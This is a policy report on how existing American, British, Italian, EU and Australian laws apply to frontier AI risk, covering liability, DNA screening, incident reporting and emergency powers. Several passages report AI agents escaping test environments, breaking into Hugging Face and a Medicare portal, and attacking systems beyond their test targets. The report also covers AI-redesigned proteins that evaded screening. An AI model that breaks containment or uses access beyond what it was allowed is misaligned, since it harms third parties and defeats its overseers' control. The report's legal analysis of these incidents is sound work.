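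Florida sued OpenAI in June after reviewing the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a mass shooting. On 28 September it asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If the court agreed, one county judge would have created something close to a licensing scheme. But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the consumer statute Florida cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI could train its models elsewhere. The court does not appear to have ruled.

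On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Most of their claims concern children and vulnerable users, but they also allege that the company misled people about its safety testing. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. A judge would find such a ban hard to enforce, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. Fines for misleading statements about testing are more realistic.

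### What securities law adds

Securities law protects investors, so it covers AI risk only where the risk matters to the value of an investment. A company that raises money may not make materially false or misleading statements, whether or not its shares trade publicly. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The SEC could also act against a developer that told investors its models could not escape their test environments when staff knew the models had done so.

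The duties grow when a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI confidentially filed with the SEC for a public offering in June 2026 (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Before the sale, it would have to publish a document describing its main risks. Investors could sue over a material error in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

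Public companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule concerns intrusions into the company's own systems, so it might not apply if a developer's AI agent broke into someone else's, even though regulators would most want to hear about that kind of incident quickly.

A company can disclose a danger to investors, continue the work that creates it, and still comply with securities law. If it truthfully said that its next model might cause a catastrophe, the SEC would have no power to stop the training run on that ground.

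### Who is liable when an agent breaks in by itself?

A developer may have to pay damages if its AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, but prosecutors would struggle to prove a crime. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending code to damage one. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI model because it is not a legal person, and a company is guilty only through the acts and intentions of the people who work for it. If every engineer expected the agent to stay inside the test environment, nobody at the company intended the break-in.

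A victim can sue for losses of at least $5,000 under the same statute, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. Congress wrote that exclusion long before AI agents existed, but a developer would cite it.

Negligence law does not require intent. A victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. Poor containment of a model trained to hack is a good example of carelessness, particularly after earlier escapes. Compensable harm is harder to show, because courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss. A hospital patient's death during an outage would support a stronger claim than a company's spending a million dollars on investigators.

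The table applies these rules to four situations.

| What the developer's staff did | Crime under the federal statute? | Negligence claim by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to break into an outside system without permission | Likely | Strong, though the victim could also claim for a deliberate wrong |
| Told it to attack a test target, and it attacked outsiders as well | Unlikely | Fairly strong if containment was poor |
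| Saw it attacking outsiders and let it continue | Possible, depending on what they knew and intended | Strong |
| Gave it an ordinary task with no sign that it might hack | Very unlikely | Weak unless the break-in was foreseeable |

The same rules apply to a customer who runs an agent, and a court could divide the loss between the customer and the developer. Bonta maintains that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models, including during testing. This is his position in an investigation, not a court ruling. The investigation is partly meant to settle who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

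Since January 2026, a California statute specifically about AI has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force will recommend which cases to prioritize, sort out overlapping investigations and act as the department's contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. They can skip this step in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

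The task force's founding memorandum concentrates on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies who use AI for fraud or other crimes. This covers the misuse of models but does not explicitly cover a developer's loss of control over one. The task force cannot create new crimes, so the problem of proving intent remains.

The task force's planned guidance could matter more to developers. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, and the task force will write guidance on evaluating compliance measures for AI. If the guidance specified how to contain a model during tests, companies would have a reason to follow it before anything went wrong. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said it would press companies to maintain internal safeguards and strengthen routine reporting on risks. But the memorandum also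 calls for advice on promoting AI "without burdensome regulation", which makes strict guidance less likely.

### What Congress can find out

Congress can investigate any subject on which it could pass a law. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony, and refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The committee can publish what it learns, which the FTC and the Commerce Department mostly can't. It can't fine a developer or halt a training run.

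Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter on 9 September 2026. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley claimed that OpenAI had let its tests continue after seeing its agents misbehave. Whether it did is the most important question for liability, but the outside assessors he cited did not determine when the company became aware of the behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

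Hawley's letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI faced no immediate penalty for a poor answer. House members had already asked OpenAI for incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear what OpenAI sent Hawley by his deadline.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. The inquiry may still continue, because Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new majorities to investigate AI companies. Democrats who could only write letters in 2026 will then chair committees with subpoena power.

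### Does the prospect of liability change conduct beforehand?

Officials and victims usually invoke these laws after the damage, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. American courts sometimes express reasonable care in negligence cases as a comparison:

a precaution is required if its cost < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose better containment would cost a developer $200 million a year, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion in damages. The figures below are illustrative.

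| Accident | Damage | Yearly chance that containment removes | Expected damage avoided | Expected liability avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data theft | $10 billion | 5% | $500 million | $500 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 million |

The threat of liability gives the developer enough reason to prevent the data theft, because it would save more in liability than it would spend on containment. Preventing the catastrophe is worth twice as much to society, but liability doesn't give the developer enough reason to do it, because the developer can't lose more than it has. Liability would deter even less if victims had only an even chance of proving their case. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, though they would have to stretch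 existing doctrine considerably.

Liability therefore deters moderate harms reasonably well but the largest harms poorly. Legal uncertainty about autonomous agents could weaken the deterrent further, because companies that doubt they would lose in court will take the threat of liability less seriously.

Lawsuits can also discourage developers from being open about danger. Florida's motion quotes warnings by OpenAI's chief executive, its chief scientist and a board member as evidence against the company. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama's subpoena demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, although the states' earlier letter had asked the company to protect whistleblowers. Investigators have good reason to want those names, but an employee who expects a subpoena may decide not to put a safety warning in writing.

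## Can regulators guard the places where harm would occur?

Regulators can make some attacks harder without regulating the AI model itself, by restricting access to what attackers need and protecting what they might target. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and a power company can fix the flaws in its control systems. Such safeguards work the same way whether the attacker used Claude, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all. Their main weakness is that somebody has to foresee the route to harm. Many of the American rules are also voluntary, unfinished or limited to organisations that take federal money.

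### From advice to a biological weapon

Suppose someone wants to make a dangerous virus. They ask a model for advice, order synthetic DNA and take it to a laboratory.

The main rules on advice about making biological or chemical weapons are two criminal statutes. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 prohibits developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. A 1998 act does much the same for chemical weapons. Both cover attempts, so a user who asks an AI model for such advice may already be committing a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the questions were part of a plan to make a weapon.

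The statutes are much weaker against the developer, and neither requires a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions. The government can ask a court to forbid a violation in advance, and LawAI considers whether it could use this power to block the release of a dangerous model. The government would have to show that the company was "knowingly" assisting a weapon-maker, but the company would have built a general tool without knowing who would misuse it. The chemical statute is slightly more promising because the government can also sue over "preparation" for a violation.

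Advice alone may not get a novice very far. Homeland Security News Wire reports that language models did not give novices a clear advantage in a 2025 laboratory trial, and that SecureBio and RAND studied the trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so these findings are only weakly reassuring.

A rule works better at the point of purchase, because the buyer needs a physical product. Under DNA-synthesis screening, a supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting in 2006. Screening nonetheless remained largely voluntary for decades. In 2024 the Biden administration made it a condition of federal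 research funding, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier has to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with NIST-verified software. The first stage of the 2024 framework set the minimum at 200. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal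 funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

This is a real penalty, but only for people who want federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part in it depends on money that Congress may not provide. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use.

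Partial coverage is a serious problem because an attacker can look for the weakest supplier. Suppose a buyer can choose among 20 suppliers, each with a 95% chance of screening properly. If those chances are independent:

chance that at least one supplier is lax = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Raising each supplier's chance to 99% would reduce the result to 18%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why it isn't enough for most suppliers to be careful. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so even a universal American rule would leave gaps.

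Screening has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in June calling for a legal requirement. The AI companies' support can be read cynically, since DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. The suppliers also have a commercial reason to agree, because careful firms currently compete with firms that save money by not screening. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

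The Department of Health and Human Services might be able to act sooner. LawAI cites a legal argument that the 2002 bioterrorism statute already lets the department require commercial suppliers to screen orders. This use of the statute is much more plausible than licensing AI models under it, because a supplier could directly provide the material for a listed pathogen. But the department has interpreted its power narrowly, and ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) calls for clearer authority from Congress.

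At the laboratory stage, the same statute supports the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone in the United States who holds a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the government and meet security rules, even if they receive no federal funding. The programme can do little about unknown laboratories, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that officials have discovered some unlicensed laboratories only by accident. A White House policy of July 2026 also makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy should help more with careless scientists than with terrorists, who will not report themselves.

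| Stage | Main rule | Whom it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from a model | Weapons statutes | Anyone who attempts to make a weapon or knowingly helps | Developers rarely know who will misuse a model |
| Purchase of DNA | Screening policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | Private buyers and foreign suppliers |
| Work with a listed pathogen | Federal Select Agent Program | Everyone in the United States | Unlisted pathogens and hidden laboratories |

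### Cyber directives and incident reports

Software flaws have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, so a regulator has to protect each target separately. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives that require federal agencies to secure their systems. A 2021 directive, for example, typically gave agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using.

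These directives bind civilian federal agencies, but not private companies or the military and intelligence agencies, which have their own rules. The June 2026 executive order required CISA to issue new directives within 30 days, but it provided rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only with access to tools and services, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. Some industries have their own binding rules. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can fine owners of the high-voltage electricity network who break mandatory cybersecurity standards.

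Congress also wanted CISA to know about attacks on private infrastructure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required the agency to write a rule under which companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*), and then missed a September target. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) puts the likely effective date in early 2027. Companies have no duty to report under the Act until the rule takes effect.

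CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The Act lets CISA subpoena information from companies that fail to report. Some companies already have narrower duties. For example, defence contractors with security clearances must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes.

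Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule will probably cover the leading AI developers. But a company has to report only the incidents it experiences, not those it causes. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer might not have to unless the agent had also compromised the developer's own systems. The hospital might not know that an AI agent was responsible. So CISA would learn of the damage within three days but could take much longer to learn that a developer had lost control of a model.

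### Banks and nuclear plants

A bank that adopts a frontier model remains responsible for how it uses the model. Banking regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and they have long expected banks to check the models behind decisions such as lending. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance on the usual method. Under that guidance, people who did not build the model should examine whether its design makes sense, monitor how it performs, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The bank should do this even for a model it buys.

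A frontier model fits this method poorly. The 2011 guidance was about models that produce numerical estimates, so it suits a credit score better than a chatbot's letter to a customer. The bank also can't inspect the weights, and the developer may update the model after the bank has tested it. The bank can still test the model on its own tasks, but it needs a lot of tests. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the bank can be 95% confident of this:

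error rate < 3 ÷ *n* (approximately)

A model that passes 3,000 tests without an error could still have a true error rate close to 0.1%. If a bank let it approve a million payments a day, it might approve 1,000 of them wrongly. This estimate holds only if real payments resemble the test cases, which an intelligent fraudster would try to prevent.

Guidance doesn't have the force of law, and regulators can narrow it or exclude a new technology from it without asking Congress. Even then, they could still use their general power to stop unsafe practices. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, includes nine financial bodies among those with relevant powers. It also reports that when the White House budget office asked agencies in 2020 to list their powers over AI, only the health department appears to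 have replied in detail.

Nuclear plants face a stricter test. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and has to show that the plant is safe. The commission's rules have long let operators make minor changes without approval, but require approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the chance of an accident or of important safety equipment failing. An operator could probably use an AI model to search maintenance records without approval, but letting the model control a reactor's emergency cooling would almost certainly require it.

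Getting that approval would be very hard. If the cooling system were allowed to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, the operator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show by testing alone that it met this limit. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied.

The nuclear rule puts the burden of proof on the plant's operator before anything goes wrong, whereas the FTC has to prove that an AI developer's practice is likely to cause injury. But the nuclear rule doesn't put that burden on the developer. If the nuclear regulator rejected a model for reactor control, the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

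### Why the Atomic Energy Act is a poor fit for AI

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information as well as reactors and nuclear material. Its category of "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The data doesn't have to come from a government laboratory, so a model might produce some by combining public sources. LawAI describes how the Department of Energy could try to base a licensing scheme on this category. The department would declare that any model failing certain safety tests was likely to produce Restricted Data, and would then require a permit for that model.

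The permit system was designed for a small number of people with a reason to see nuclear secrets. It would not work well for a chatbot with millions of users, most of whom would never ask about weapons. The Act's ban on disclosing data also applies only if the person disclosing it has reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The government would struggle to prove this about a developer before a model's release, particularly if the developer had trained the model to refuse questions about weapons.

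The government might also lose on free-speech grounds. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. An order against an open-weight model could fail in the same way. A licence under the Act would also not address pathogens or cyberattacks, even if a model posed both dangers.

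### Does it matter which model the attacker uses?

The strongest argument for guarding targets is that it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. American officials can't recall an open-weight model or make a Chinese company add safeguards, but they can require a DNA supplier in California to screen an order from someone who used such a model. That screening also applies if the buyer used stolen weights or a jailbroken model. Similarly, when a hospital fixes a software flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it, whichever model they use.

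Regulators can broadly guard the places where harm would occur, but the capability of the model still matters. In October 2025, researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers used, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests took place on computers, and nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. It is fairly encouraging that defenders found the gap first and that screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. But the episode also shows that a safeguard that works against one generation of models can fail against the next.

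New pathogens could be a harder problem. In August 2026, scientists published the genomes of 16 working viruses that AI had designed. These viruses infect only bacteria, but a future design might resemble nothing on a government list. One answer is for DNA suppliers to screen sequences for what they do instead of what they look like. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out in October that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed for this kind of screening. NIST will now write new screening standards, though scientists can't always predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

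Loss of control is even less predictable. A misbehaving agent might never order DNA or attack a power station. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, which few planners would have ranked high on a list of critical infrastructure. Federal agencies could use sector risk assessments to look for new routes to harm, but they no longer have to assess AI every year.

Some protections don't require predicting how harm would occur. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whatever its origin. Offline copies of data are similarly useful after an unexpected cyberattack. These measures limit the damage but don't prevent the attack, and they would help little if a pathogen spread faster than hospitals could respond.

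Regulators therefore can't ignore the models completely, even if they put most of their effort into protecting targets. Testing a new model before release could reveal that it can design DNA sequences that screening software misses, or find a kind of software flaw that older models couldn't. DNA suppliers and infrastructure operators would then have time to prepare, whereas without such tests they might first learn about the capability from an attack.

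## How far have other countries gone with the laws they had?

Italy has gone further than the United Kingdom or Australia, using a privacy law to force ChatGPT offline for four weeks in 2023. British policy since 2023 has been to rely on existing regulators, but none of them can require testing of a frontier model or block its release. In Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, and no existing law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government.

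### The British policy of relying on regulators

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper with five principles for AI:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right.

The principles had no legal force. Each regulator was to apply them in its own field with the powers it already had, so the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with banks and the medicines regulator with diagnostic software. The government cited flexibility, agility and innovation as its reasons for not creating a new regulator or statute, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. A parliamentary statement republished by Wired-Gov records that early in 2024 the government asked regulators to report by the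 end of April on how they were applying the principles.

The policy works reasonably well when a product falls within one regulator's field. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law applied to such agents. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to British customers. The authority's threat was credible because since 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without having to go to court first.

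No British regulator is responsible for frontier models as such. If a new model could help someone design a pathogen, the Information Commissioner's Office could ask about personal data and the Health and Safety Executive could inspect British laboratories, but neither could decide whether the developer may release the model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that regulators can't test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

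Several regulators, however, told the committee that they lacked resources more than statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The ICO said that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. They may well be right about their own fields, but a larger budget would not entitle any of them to demand an unreleased model.

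The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise to test such a model but no statutory powers. In May 2024, a Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, according to a press notice on Wired-Gov. The government later planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening its "voluntary collaboration role", so the plan might not have given the institute a right of access.

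AISI can still influence ministers. In November 2026 it warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read the passage to MPs. 10 Downing Street says he then asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he had no power to order either.

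### What could ministers do in an AI emergency?

If an AI agent had spread through hospital networks and was shutting down equipment, three British statutes might help, but each applies in different circumstances.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much the broadest. Its definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by causing deaths or disrupting health services, energy or communications. It also includes terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The government can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Act if three conditions hold:

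1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it.
3. The need is urgent, and existing law might be too slow or too weak.

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious damage. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, as long as each measure is proportionate. Ministers could order a British data centre to switch off its servers, make network operators block the agent's traffic, or requisition computers for the response. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

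The hospital example would probably meet the conditions. Ministers would struggle to justify regulations against a model just because it could be used for such an attack, since they would have to argue that an emergency was "about to occur". That could be plausible if intelligence showed a group preparing to use the model, but less so if the only evidence was a worrying test result.

No British government appears to have used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new emergency statute. Smaller incidents may not need it. After the November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government took services offline as a precaution, which it could do because they were its own. LBC reports that benefit payments continued.

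Geography is a more serious limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Emergency regulations could block British users' access to a model running in Virginia but could not shut the model down. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Ministers could give orders to staff at its London headquarters, although much of its computing may be elsewhere.

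The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister "call in" an acquisition for review if he reasonably suspects that a person has gained, or is about to gain, control of a company or asset in a way that may put national security at risk. For a company, control usually starts at more than 25% of the shares or votes. Assets include ideas, information and techniques of economic value, such as software or source code, and a person can gain control of one by acquiring a right to use it.

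This definition could cover a licence that gives a foreign company a copy of a model's weights. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, the first deal it blocked under the Act. During a review, a minister can issue an interim order to prevent the parties from completing the deal or sharing sensitive information. Breaking an order can bring up to five years in prison.

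But training a model is not an acquisition. If a British company developed a dangerous model with its own staff and computers, the minister would have no deal to call in. The Act also doesn't cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, so the minister can't use it to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. It would be almost useless in the hospital emergency, unless a recent deal had given somebody control of the agent.

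The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search engines, and pornography sites. It also covers some chatbots, for example because they search several websites at once. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a provider and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a provider keeps breaking its duties, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet companies or app stores to block the service.

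These duties mostly concern what people see, such as terrorist material or content harmful to children. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. An AI agent could hack into a hospital's computers without showing anyone any content, so Ofcom might have no breach to investigate.

The Act does have an emergency provision. If a minister has reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security, the minister can direct Ofcom to prioritise certain work on media literacy. The minister can also have Ofcom require companies to publish how they are responding to the threat. These measures might reduce panic or false rumours during an attack, but they wouldn't stop the agent.

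### Parliament's call for an AI bill

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a statute covering AI in every sector. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), recommends a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. Developers of high-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

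The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Under its approach, a system that screens benefit claims might therefore count as high-risk, while a model that is good at hacking might not, unless Parliament wrote the categories to cover catastrophic risk. But the committee also proposed banning the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, with the details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq.

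The Commons business committee's proposal of November 2026 is closer to what catastrophic risk requires. The proposed regulator would be separate from AISI and could pause dangerous training and testing and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division would let AISI keep cooperating with developers, though companies might share less if they expected its findings to reach the regulator.

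The government first responded to the human rights committee by emphasising its investment in testing. A spokesperson said that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The full reply, due by 14 November, came late. In it, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory basis for AISI, but promised to keep the existing framework under review, the Society for Computers & Law reports. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had criticised this kind of wait-and-see approach because it means noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

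Private members' bills are another possible route, and one, a UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, has already been introduced. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets a national authority order a company to stop processing personal data. "Processing" covers nearly anything a company can do with information about people, including collecting it to train a model. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power against several chatbot developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

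| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Main grounds | No clear legal basis for using personal data in training, too little information for the people concerned, inaccurate output about people, no age checks | Unsatisfactory answers about what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China |
| Duration | OpenAI restored the service on 28 April 2023 | No fixed end date |
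| Conditions of return | A privacy notice, ways to object to the use of data and to correct or delete it, a new legal basis for training, and age checks | No comparable public list |

The ChatGPT order came ten days after a software fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante restricted the processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. Anthropic responded similarly to the US order of June 2026, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could identify the affected users well enough to keep the service running elsewhere.

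The Garante published its conditions on 11 April, giving OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them and until the end of September to introduce fuller age verification. OpenAI met the first deadline, and the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for the earlier violations, which OpenAI contested.

The published list was a strength of the Italian approach because OpenAI knew what it had to change and by when, whereas Anthropic's June order included no conditions for regaining permission. But none of the Italian conditions was about dangerous capabilities, so changes such as a better privacy notice would not have made ChatGPT any less useful to a hacker. Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, stayed available in Italy throughout because the order concerned OpenAI's handling of data and not the model.

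Many Italians also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time.

DeepSeek was less cooperative. The Garante asked it for information on 28 January 2025, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could download the model and run it without sending data to the company.

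Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, would find it harder to issue an order against OpenAI today. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act separately. Since February 2024 it has provided its European services through an Irish company, which makes Ireland's data protection authority the lead regulator for most complaints. The Garante can still take urgent measures within Italy, but normally for no more than three months.

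### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. GPT-4 probably exceeds the EU threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

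Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require developers to restrict or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The GDPR gives regulators no comparable power to act on a model's ability to hack or design weapons.

The Act still leaves a gap in oversight before a model's release. Its duties mainly apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they cover a model that a company only tests or uses internally. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, but Meta refused to sign it.

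### The Medicare portal in Australia

Australia has also chosen to rely on existing law. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it immediately.

The Privacy Act 1988 helps explain how such a delay can happen. An organisation that suspects a serious data breach has up to 30 days to assess it, and must notify the Information Commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to believe the breach is serious. But this duty falls on whoever holds the exposed information, which for Medicare is Services Australia, the agency that runs it. The 30 days don't start until the agency suspects a breach. The developer whose agent caused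 the intrusion may know about it first and have no duty under these rules to tell anyone.

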